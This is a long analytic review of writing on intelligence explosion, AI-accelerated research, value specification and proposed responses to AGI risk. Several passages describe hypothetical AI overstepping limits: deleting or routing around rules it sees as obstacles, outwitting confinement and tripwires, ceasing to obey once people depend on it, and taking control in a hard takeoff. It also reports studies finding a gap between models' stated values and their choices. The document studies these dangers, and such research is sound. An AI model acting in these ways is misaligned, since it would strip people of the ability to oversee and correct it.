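- **Size.** A brain has to fit in a skull, with 85 to 100 billion neurons. A machine could fill a warehouse.
- **Speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and programs can move to faster hardware.
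- **Serial depth.** Neurons fire slowly, so a brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence.
- **Copying.** The first AI may take decades of research. The second takes only another computer, and it inherits everything the first has learned.
- **Editing.** Programmers can change a digital mind precisely, test the result and undo it.
- **Shared goals.** Copies that want the same thing avoid many of the conflicts that hamper human organisations.
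- **Rationality.** Designers could leave out the biases that people have.

Copying is probably the strongest of the listed advantages. A course improves only the person who takes it, but if one AI becomes 10 per cent better at earning money, its owner can replace every other copy with it and make the whole workforce 10 per cent better. None of this requires the machine to redesign itself. A million copies of a competent researcher, each running ten times as fast as a person, would be formidable even if none were cleverer than the first. Muehlhauser and Salamon could have made more of this, because it means that the danger does not depend wholly on the explosion.

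Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that an explosion would come from combining AI's advantages with convergent instrumental goals, an idea they take from Omohundro and Bostrom. Self-improvement is one of these goals, so an AI that designs AI better than people do has a reason to start the feedback loop. They add that the "self" in "self-improvement" is misleading, because the loop would be the same whether an AI edited its own program, wrote a new one, or worked with others on the next generation.

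Muehlhauser and Salamon say little about why the loop of self-improvement should keep going, and refer readers to Chalmers. They mention the debates about how fast the takeoff would be and whether one system or many would become dominant, but set both aside.

### McDermott's complexity objection

Drew McDermott, one of the critics Chalmers had answered, also raised an objection from the mathematics of computation. An algorithm can solve any problem in the class P in a time that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in the class NP, it can at least check a proposed solution that fast. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, which would mean that the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows much faster. McDermott argued that if they are right, there is no extendible method in Chalmers's sense, and hence no intelligence explosion.

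Muehlhauser and Salamon accept that P and NP probably differ but deny that this matters. McDermott's formal version requires each improved program to solve all the problems of a certain size in a very hard class, with the size growing at every step and the running time staying within a polynomial limit. They argue that an intelligence explosion requires only that programs improve until they vastly outperform humans, who cannot solve the hardest problems efficiently either.

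This is a good answer. The limit concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and engineers get by with approximate solutions to typical cases. Sotala and Yampolskiy report McDermott's remark that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. The answer deals with this too, because "far beyond humans" is a much lower bar than "indefinitely". But it does not show that improvement continues that far, since gains might shrink for reasons unrelated to P and NP.

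### The arithmetic of partly automated research

Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that as long as machines do only some of AI research, the steps that still need people limit its pace. They add that the pace could rise sharply once machines take over those steps too.

The relevant formula is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl stated for computers with several processors. If people do a share *h* of the work at their old speed and machines do the rest *s* times as fast, the work takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its original time. If the machines' part takes no time, only *h* is left. Research that is half human then goes twice as fast as before, research that is 10 per cent human goes ten times as fast, and research that is 1 per cent human goes a hundred times as fast.

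In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, which appeared online in December 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) use a similar calculation to warn about a false sense of security. They write that halving the human share of development can at most double its speed, which may look harmless, but that cutting the share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent could make development "ninety-nine times faster". In a note, they compare the relationship to Amdahl's law.

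By Amdahl's law the factor is 50, because the work goes from twice its original speed to a hundred times. Their previous sentence leads to the same answer. If each halving of the human share can at most double the speed, dividing that share by 50 can at most multiply the speed by 50. The 99 probably comes from the ratio of machine work to human work, which rises from 1:1 to 99:1, but that ratio does not measure the project's speed.

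The slip doesn't weaken their warning, since a factor of 50 is alarming enough. A bigger problem is that both numbers assume machines do their part infinitely fast. If machines are instead 20 times as fast as people, research that is half human takes 52.5 per cent of its original time and research that is 1 per cent human takes 5.95 per cent, a gain of about ninefold. By that stage, machines running experiments and training new systems take up most of the remaining time, so removing the last human would hardly help.

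### Thorstad's growth objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the same arithmetic as a reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the last tenth, it gets at most ten times faster. The process also includes building chip factories, mining materials and generating power, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

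Both sides have the formula right, but they disagree about whether the part that is hard to improve disappears. Muehlhauser and Salamon are thinking of human insight, which a human-level AI could supply by definition. Thorstad is thinking mainly of physical processes and of software that may already be near its best possible performance, and replacing human researchers with machines would not be enough to remove either limit.

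Bottlenecks are one of Thorstad's five reasons for scepticism. He also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that growth runs into physical limits, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. He is criticising Chalmers and Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Muehlhauser and Salamon don't commit to a growth curve like this, so part of Thorstad's criticism doesn't apply to them. But they rely on Chalmers for the mechanism, and Thorstad identifies another weakness in Chalmers's comparison with Turing, which is that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made.

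Muehlhauser and Salamon list the exhaustion of easy discoveries as something that may slow progress toward human-level AI, but they do not mention it again when they discuss progress beyond that level, where it also applies. Thorstad gives figures for this effect in two fields. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, continued only because companies added more people and money.

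The semiconductor figures can also support the other side. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, or slightly more than four halvings. If machines had been doing the research, and research effort had doubled whenever chip capacity did, effort would have grown far faster than difficulty and progress would have sped up. Diminishing returns therefore stop a feedback loop only if difficulty grows faster than the research effort that each improvement makes available. Thorstad can reply with his bottleneck argument that doubling computing power does not double research, and whether that is true is an empirical question.

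Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power is weaker. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. But the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument, and no less of a problem for anyone who predicts an explosion.

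### AI research in 2025 and 2026

When Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote, AI did almost none of the work of AI research. By 2026 it was doing enough for outsiders to try to measure its effect on the research. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

Early attempts looked at individual programmers, and the results were confusing. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced developers took about a fifth longer when they could use AI tools. A follow-up gave no reliable answer because, as METR (2026) explained that February, developers held back tasks that they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If people withhold the tasks where AI helps them most, the experiment will understate the help, and METR thought the tools were probably speeding developers up more than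 before.

People's own estimates have the opposite weakness. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported larger gains in speed than in the value of their work to their team. The research group Epoch AI studied the output of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had language models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of contributor-days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

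Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in that quarter as they had in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concluded that coding agents at least double a researcher's overall output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The bottleneck argument came up again in the discussion of Kwa's note. If half of a researcher's time used to go on other work, that work is a strict bottleneck, and nobody writes useless code, then code output could not have tripled, let alone grown eightfold. So either the bottleneck is less strict than that or much of the extra code is worth little, and it's impossible to tell which by counting code.

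The most direct evidence comes from a study of a whole company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

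The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The tests consist largely of well-specified tasks, which may not reflect messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. In August the company had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of that report was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible.

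Taken at face value, the figures mean that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, automating about 40 per cent of the work would produce this speed-up if machines did that share instantly. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that at this stage the speed-up still looks reassuringly small.

There is now evidence for one step in Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument, that AI can speed up the making of better AI. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of improved systems to speed up research more than the last, even as the work gets harder. A single doubling is consistent with that pattern, but also with a one-time gain that levels off once the easy tasks are automated. Several years of such measurements could show which is happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic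 risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, where the company had planned to take extra care.

### Control

Muehlhauser and Salamon compare people after an intelligence explosion to the apes who watched humans take over the planet. People would have nothing to offer machines that do everything better, and so could not bargain with them. The familiar danger is that these machines would be indifferent to human values.

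Muehlhauser and Salamon favour giving the AI the right goals before it becomes too powerful to correct, but they see two obstacles to this remedy. First, many kinds of AI may have no clear "slot" into which a programmer could put a goal. Their examples include brain emulations, whose inherited code nobody designed, and programs produced by simulated evolution. Second, even if there is a slot, people may not know what to write in it. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter is about this difficulty of specifying values.

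Muehlhauser and Salamon expect little from external constraints, such as sealing the AI off, threatening it, or installing tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves. They argue that humans would have to outwit a superhuman intelligence, and nobody should be confident that they could. Even if these measures worked perfectly, a careful team could confine only its own AI, and less careful teams may be close behind, so confinement only delays the danger. A Friendly AI with enough of a lead could stop anyone from building an unsafe one.

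The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI", a global guardian that would delay the singularity so that people have time to decide what kind they want. Muehlhauser and Salamon would welcome the time but suspect that the guardian is about as hard to build as a Friendly AI. It too would need precisely specified goals, and it would have to keep them through radical changes to its program and its model of the world. They give no proof, and their suspicion may be wrong. The guardian needs to preserve the status quo for some decades, which may be easier to specify than everything humans value. How hard it is to keep its goals stable also depends on how much it has to modify itself, and a designer might forbid self-modification.

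Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. They call this approach differential intellectual progress. Bostrom had proposed in 2002 that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon extend his proposal from technology to knowledge in general because they think a safe AI also depends on answers in decision theory and the theory of value.

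The principle is hard to apply because much research serves both purposes. A better understanding of how AI systems represent goals, for example, would help make them both safe and powerful. The chapter gives no test for distinguishing safety research from capability research. The feedback loop also makes the advice harder to follow, because a company whose AI speeds up its capability research must speed up its safety research at least as much to keep safety ahead.

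### Hanson on descendants

In the commentary printed after the chapter, Robin Hanson sets aside nearly everything in it about AI. He argues that Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry follows from the general fact that "accelerating rates of change increase intergenerational conflicts", whether or not our successors are machines or get their power from intelligence. Human power has long been growing at an increasing rate, and values have changed faster along with it. People therefore live to see younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike. Hanson quotes the chapter's passage on superior machines and replaces "machines" with "descendants".

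Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon want something much stricter. Hanson calls people who want this "value totalitarians" because he thinks that, like political totalitarians, they would sacrifice growth for control. He says the plan requires AI with a transparent design to be among the early and efficient kinds. It also requires either that every team agree to use good values, or that the first team to succeed use them and then stop all the others. He doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power needed to try, though he allows that it belongs among the options.

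The comparison with children is the weak part of Hanson's commentary. A later LessWrong post that reprints it, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, argues that you could also call a computer virus your descendant, and nobody would conclude that we owe it the freedom we owe our children. Hanson would have to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The post also rejects the charge of brainwashing. Anyone building an AI must choose a design, and one that leads to hostile goals shapes the machine just as much as one that leads to friendly goals. One reader added that human generations disagree within a narrow range, and few have had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents.

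Hanson correctly read the chapter as a warning about emulated humans, since it names emulations among the systems without a slot for goals. Another reader thought he had misread it, and that the authors meant machines only loosely modelled on the brain. Hanson also has a fair point that an emulation of a decent person would start out with human values, and the chapter does not explain why the lack of a slot should then matter so much.

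His list of requirements has held up better than his analogy. The most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learn their behaviour in training, and designers have nowhere in them to write down a utility function. Several companies are building these systems at the same time, and none can stop the others.

This reflects an older disagreement about whether an explosion would be local. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of that idea. In the scenario that Hanson describes and doubts, a small team with tiny resources finds one great innovation in software design, and its single AI quickly outgrows everyone else. The 2012 chapter takes no side on this, but its advice depends on the answer. If one project can pull far ahead, the safety of its AI matters a great deal. If many projects advance together,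 a safe first AI would be only one of several powerful systems, and its makers would still have to deal with the others.

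## Muehlhauser and Helm on why human values are hard to specify

Muehlhauser and Salamon left the companion chapter to address what goal designers should write into an AI, if they can write one in. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that nobody yet knows, because human values are complex and people have a poor understanding of their own. They take their examples from moral philosophy and their evidence from psychology and neuroscience.

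Yudkowsky had already argued for the complexity of value in his essays. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that brings about whatever future scores highest on a function its user supplies. You want your mother out of a burning building, so you ask for a future in which she is far from its centre, and the pump throws her out of the building. If you add that she must survive, she may still be burned. The pump also has a button for rejecting outcomes you regret, but if a falling beam kills you before you can press it, the outcome still scores well.

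Yudkowsky granted that, because a brain is finite, some finite description would cover every judgement you would make about such outcomes. His thesis is that even the shortest description is long. The thesis leaves open whether a machine could acquire the description without anyone writing it out.

Muehlhauser and Helm write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good character. For instance, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because people with high IQs commit fewer crimes.

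### The Golem Genie

An unstoppable genie appears and says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. The genie is powerful enough to reach its goals by means nobody would expect, and it follows specifications exactly, without common sense to fill the gaps.

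Suppose you tell the genie to satisfy as many human desires as possible. It could do this by changing what people desire. To illustrate the chapter's argument, imagine two candidates who both want to win the same election. The genie can satisfy at most one of them by arranging the vote. If it instead rewires both to want only to lie on the ground, it can satisfy both with almost no effort. It can resolve conflicts within one person the same way. Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. No world can satisfy both choices, so it is easier to rewire the person.

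If you forbade the genie to change anyone's desires, you would have to list which changes are acceptable, because schools, friendships and advertisements change desires too. That list would make the specification longer.

Pleasure is no better as a goal. The genie might fill the universe with the smallest minds that can feel pleasure, each repeating its most pleasurable experience. If pleasure is defined by its neurobiology, as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, the genie could add that gloss to the experience of lying still. A genie told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everyone.

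Muehlhauser and Helm call these examples intuition pumps and admit the examples cannot show that every moral theory fails. They name thirteen theories they did not test, including virtue ethics and Kant's, and invite readers to try them. Under most of the theories they do test, the genie would maximise or minimise one quantity, which makes failures easiest to find.

They also reject rules. An AI will treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and may delete it or build another machine without it. A rule inside its goals needs definitions, and defining "harm" as pain raises the same problem they found with pleasure.

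Muehlhauser and Helm give one paragraph to teaching a machine values from examples, and it relies on a story told by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. An army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees, and it did well at first but failed on new photographs. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. A machine could learn the wrong moral principle in the same way, and a superintelligence would create situations unlike any in its training. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe.

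### What people know about their own values

Petter Johansson and colleagues showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed each man his choice and asked him to explain it, but sometimes they secretly swapped in the other photograph first. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One praised the woman's smile, though the woman he had picked looked solemn.

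Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose brain hemispheres could no longer communicate. When he showed the word "walk" to one man's right hemisphere, the man got up and walked away. Asked why, the man said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the word.

Both studies show that people unknowingly make up reasons for what they do. They are weaker evidence that people don't know what they want, because a preference between two strangers' faces, seen for a few seconds, is slight and easy to lose track of. People would notice a swap involving someone they care about, such as their own child.

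On moral values, the chapter cites Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Joshua Greene, who argue that rule-based moral thinking, which Kant took to be rational, is largely emotional. Greene adds that it may often just rationalise a reaction people have already had. The chapter also reports that moral judgements shift with the smell of fresh bread, a trace of foul-smelling spray or a feeling of being clean. This is its weakest evidence, because the paper it cites for the bread, by Robert Baron and Jill Thomley, studied how pleasant scents affect helpfulness and task performance, and psychologists have since had trouble reproducing many small effects of this kind.

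In neuroeconomics, Paul Glimcher's 2010 review describes neurons in primates whose firing rates encode the expected value of the available actions. Economists since Milton Friedman had said only that people behave as if they were maximising utility. Several processes feed into the values these neurons encode. A habit system repeats whatever brought a reward before, while a "model-based" system works from a picture of the result a person wants. Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel report that value also shifts with what people are looking at, and De Martino and colleagues report that it shifts with whether people think they own the thing. So there may be no single stored list of values for a programmer to copy.

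### What people would want on reflection

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine should serve the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. People have desires about their desires. For example, someone may want cake and wish not to want it. The proposal is an ideal preference theory, also called a full information theory. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is another such theory, and it applies the idea to humanity as a whole.

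Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers arrived at these theories. If whatever you desire is good for you, then a drug you desire is good for you even if you know nothing about its long-term effects. So philosophers counted only what you would desire with full information. Because you might not understand that information, they also imagined you with greater intellectual capacities and experience of every life open to you. But this informed self may want things that don't suit you, as when the informed self of an uneducated labourer longs to prove theorems. Peter Railton therefore proposed that your good is what your informed self would want you to want in your actual situation.

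Extrapolation is attractive for an AI because it leaves room for moral progress, rather than permanently fixing the values people held when the AI was switched on. Muehlhauser and Helm also hope that it would simplify people's values and make them more alike. In their example, one person wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and their desires converge once both learn that neither exists. The example assumes an answer to the question on which the two people disagree.

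### Objections to ideal preferences

In a LessWrong post, Muehlhauser and a co-author called crazy88 considered four objections that the philosopher David Sobel had published in 1994. Your informed self would give different advice at different times, and it is not clear which advice should count. If you can judge some lives only by living them, your informed self would also have to live each one in turn and forget it before the next. When all the memories came back, it might be unable to weigh those lives fairly, or it might go mad. And having experienced much better lives, it might decide that the ordinary you would be better off dead.

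Muehlhauser and crazy88 proposed simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain. This produces one answer without requiring any one version to live every life. But no version could compare all the lives either, and they conceded that the fourth objection probably still stands.

Connie Rosati doubted that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes sense. Reviewing her article, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". To appreciate either life fully, you must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no settled character from which to prefer one. Norlin points out that Rosati's argument does not apply to theories that require only as much information as the person can take in.

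Shemmer found a problem in Railton's version. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but his wish shows what is good for him, not what is good for the neighbour. Your informed self also has its own goals, so its wishes for you show what is good for you only if it is benevolent. But being benevolent means promoting your well-being, which the theory is supposed to define.

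David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. People clean a watch because there is a correct time for it to show, but if desires make things good, there seems to be nothing comparable for better desires to match. Sobel (2009) defended the preference for informed desires in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, arguing that information lets people form desires about an option as it really is, much as cleaning the palate between ice-cream flavours lets a taster judge each one properly.

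An AI designer can largely ignore Enoch's objection because, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 note, extrapolation is only meant to help an AI find out what people value. If there is a correct answer independent of the procedure, that only helps. But the worry that the procedure gives several answers, or none, is as serious for a machine as for a definition, because a program has to produce an output.

### From the brain to the machine

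The chapter overstates how strongly the complexity of values in the brain implies that they are hard to specify. The brain also adds two numbers in a complicated way, even though addition is simple. A designer needs to know how long a description of people's values would be, and that description could be far simpler than the neurons that compute those values.

Muehlhauser and Helm partly accept this near the end, suggesting that people may have a "hidden" utility function in the model-based system, which habits often override. Researchers might be able to extract it by predicting when habits interfere, rather than treating inconsistent choices as random noise, as earlier software did. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore use the same neuroscience to argue that values are complex and as a reason to hope that they are simpler than they look.

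The studies of self-knowledge support a narrower conclusion, that people cannot write their values down. This matters only if values have to be written down. Programs have learned to recognise cats from photographs, even though nobody can write down the rule by which people recognise one. The complexity of value therefore rules out short slogans and probably hand-written code, but it leaves open learning, one of the responses Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed. The chapter's only arguments against learning are the story about the tanks and the point about new situations.

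In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm also assume that their genie is a future AI with a utility function, rather than one of the reinforcement learning systems of their day, which maximise a reward signal.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, explicitly criticized the genie argument. He argued that an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers protested that they had not meant it to put everyone on a dopamine drip, it could not coherently ignore them. He expected safer AI to come from networks that satisfy many weak constraints at once.

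This overlooks that an AI can, without contradiction, know exactly what its programmers meant and have some other goal. People know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, and they still use contraceptives. But Loosemore was right to doubt that advanced AI had to be a logic engine with an explicit goal, since today's neural networks are much closer to the systems he preferred.

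### Language models

By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they had. His argument was about specifying human values, by which he meant having a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad. MIRI had called this hard, and he thought GPT-4 was well on the way to doing it about as well as an ordinary person. He was not saying that MIRI's researchers had expected AI to fail to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about those values.

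Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, who discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so badly at such a task. He also quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it matched people at science.

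Barnett is right about literalness. A language model fills in conditions that its user never stated, which the Golem Genie cannot do. Good proposed something close to this in 1982, in a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote in a footnote. He imagined giving a machine discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour people called ethical, and letting it form general theories from them.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested how well language models recognise values. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten values, such as security or benevolence. Given a value and four possible actions, four models picked the matching action 88.7 per cent of the time. Two experts who tried 50 of the questions averaged 91.3 per cent. When ten models chose freely, their preferences among the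 ten values correlated at 0.99 with the average of 47 Americans.

The Americans disagreed widely with each other, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Matching their average doesn't settle whose values a model should serve, a question the chapter had listed as unsolved. Sensible answers to today's questions also fall short of what people would want on reflection. Barnett treats meeting that standard as an ideal to hope for and thinks avoiding extinction requires much less.

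Knowing values is also different from acting on them. Huang and colleagues gave the models a standard questionnaire about their own values, and the models' answers correlated at only 0.32 with their choices in the Reddit scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in six models and finds that the mismatch varied with the value, culture and topic.

These results are weak evidence about whether models care. The correlation for people was 0.41, and nobody concludes that people have no values. Each correlation also compares scores on just ten values, so a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. Testing ten models hardly narrows that interval, because their choices in the scenarios were almost identical. The "actions" were multiple-choice answers to strangers' problems, which are weak evidence of what an AI would do if it had real power.

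In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the text AIs learn from includes the idea of free people getting what they want. But they do not expect an AI to acquire a preference for every idea it reads about, and they call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target".

How narrow it is depends on what the AI is for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* agrees that alien motives are a real problem in a system that optimizes hard for long-term results. It argues that designers should aim instead for AI that follows instructions safely, which tolerates more error. Suppose a learned model for evaluating plans wrongly approves one disastrous plan in a million. An assistant that considers ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of encountering one. An optimizer that searches a billion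 plans will encounter about a thousand, and if one of them scores higher than every good plan, the optimizer will choose it. Barnett's suggestion of using a future language model's judgments as the value function carries this danger if that function is given to something like the Golem Genie.

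## Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AGI risk

Muehlhauser and Helm explained why an AI's goals are hard to specify but offered few remedies. Other people had suggested dozens in journals, popular books, blog posts and unpublished manuscripts. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected these suggestions, sorted them into groups and gave an opinion on each in a 33-page journal article that cites more than 300 works. When Sotala announced the survey's 2013 version, he called it the first comprehensive one in the field and said it should contain at least every major kind of proposal.

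### Two routes to danger

Sotala and Yampolskiy count a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people. They give two separate reasons to expect such a risk from AGI, and only one involves a sudden jump in what machines can do.

In the slower route, people come to depend on AGIs. Employers replace workers with machines when this saves money, but the AI of 2012 often needed a redesign for each new task. An AGI could learn new jobs by itself, so the incentive to build one grows as the remaining human work requires more flexibility. AGIs might begin as obedient tools, but as they took over more decisions, people would find it harder to do without them, even if they stopped obeying. Narrow systems can already act faster than their supervisors. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share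 prices.

The faster route is a hard takeoff, in which an AGI effectively takes control of the world within a few years. Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had reserved the term for a period of months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended the period to a few years because society might not react properly even in that time. The longer period also makes a hard takeoff more plausible.

A hard takeoff could begin with a hardware overhang. If the software for AGI arrives late, computers may by then be powerful enough for its owners to run thousands or millions of copies immediately. Whether the computers of 2012 were already powerful enough depends on which estimate of the brain's computing capacity you use. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10^14 operations per second and Bostrom estimated about 10^17, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 performed 10^16. If the operations are roughly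 comparable, that machine could have run a hundred brains on Moravec's estimate and a tenth of one on Bostrom's.

In a speed explosion, AGIs design faster hardware and run on it, so they finish the next generation of hardware sooner. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, any number of generations would fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually end the process, and it could be quick only if machines also did most of the manufacturing.

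The remaining possibility is an intelligence explosion, in which AGIs become better thinkers as well as faster ones. Hall had objected that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to work alone on improving itself. But a community of AGIs trading with one another could still improve rapidly and leave people behind.

A slow takeoff is not necessarily safer than a fast one. It gives people time to correct mistakes, but it also lets many AGIs compete, and those that respect human values may lose to those that don't. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore look for responses that work at either speed. They add that making some AGIs safe is not enough, which they say people frequently forget. A full solution also has to ensure that nearly all the others are safe or cannot do much harm.

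### The classification

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the responses into three groups. Societal proposals concern what people and governments do, external constraints limit an AGI from outside, and internal constraints are built into its design. The table condenses their summary table and adds their verdicts.

| Class | Type of response | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Do nothing | AGI is distant; little risk; let them kill us | Unjustified |
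| Societal | Integrate AGIs with society | Legal and economic controls; foster positive values | Needs safe AGIs first |
| Societal | Regulate research | Review boards; fund safety research; differential progress; mass surveillance | Worth supporting, perhaps infeasible |
| Societal | Enhance human capabilities | Uploading | May buy time |
| Societal | Relinquish technology | Outlaw AGI; restrict hardware | Not viable |
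| External | AGI confinement | Safe questions; virtual worlds; resetting; checks and balances | Useful at limited intelligence |
| External | AGI enforcement | AGIs that police other AGIs | Depends on internal constraints |
| Internal | Oracle AI | AGI that only answers questions | A stepping stone |
| Internal | Top-down design | Asimov's three laws; categorical imperative; voluntary joyous growth; utilitarianism; value learning | Value learning most promising in the long run |
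| Internal | Bottom-up and hybrid design | Evolutionary invariants; evolved morality; reinforcement learning; human-like AGI | Only human-like AGI has some promise |
| Internal | AGI Nanny | Temporary global guardian | Promising, perhaps unworkable |
| Internal | Formal verification | Proofs that goals stay the same | Only route to high confidence, perhaps impossible |
| Internal | Motivational weaknesses | High discount rates; easily satiable goals; calculated indifference; programmed restrictions; legal machine language | Useful, but not alone |

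The scheme covers almost any proposal but does not show which route to danger each one addresses. Confinement, for instance, might stop an AGI from seizing power, but it would not help a society that has come to depend on obedient machines. Some of the boundaries between categories are also arbitrary. Oracle AI counts as an internal constraint, although its owners would use it much as they would use a confined AGI.

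### Societal proposals

Sotala and Yampolskiy say that anyone who ignores AGI risk must be confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that nobody can do much useful work on it yet, or that it would not matter if machines destroyed humanity. This is too strict. Someone who thinks human survival matters might give each of the other three claims a probability of 60 per cent, and so not be confident of any of them. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all three are false is only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent.

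Even a 6.4 per cent chance is a good reason to study the problem. People generally consider asteroid impacts that would threaten civilisation worth studying, though in many models they are at least 500,000 years apart on average. Even at one impact every 100,000 years, a rate consistent with some models, the chance in any one century would be only about 0.1 per cent.

Proposals to integrate AGIs with society accept that AGIs are coming. Hanson argued that people should care less about what AGIs want than about whether they respect property rights. Young people could band together and take retirees' savings, but they don't, and AGIs might similarly let humanity retire on its wealth.

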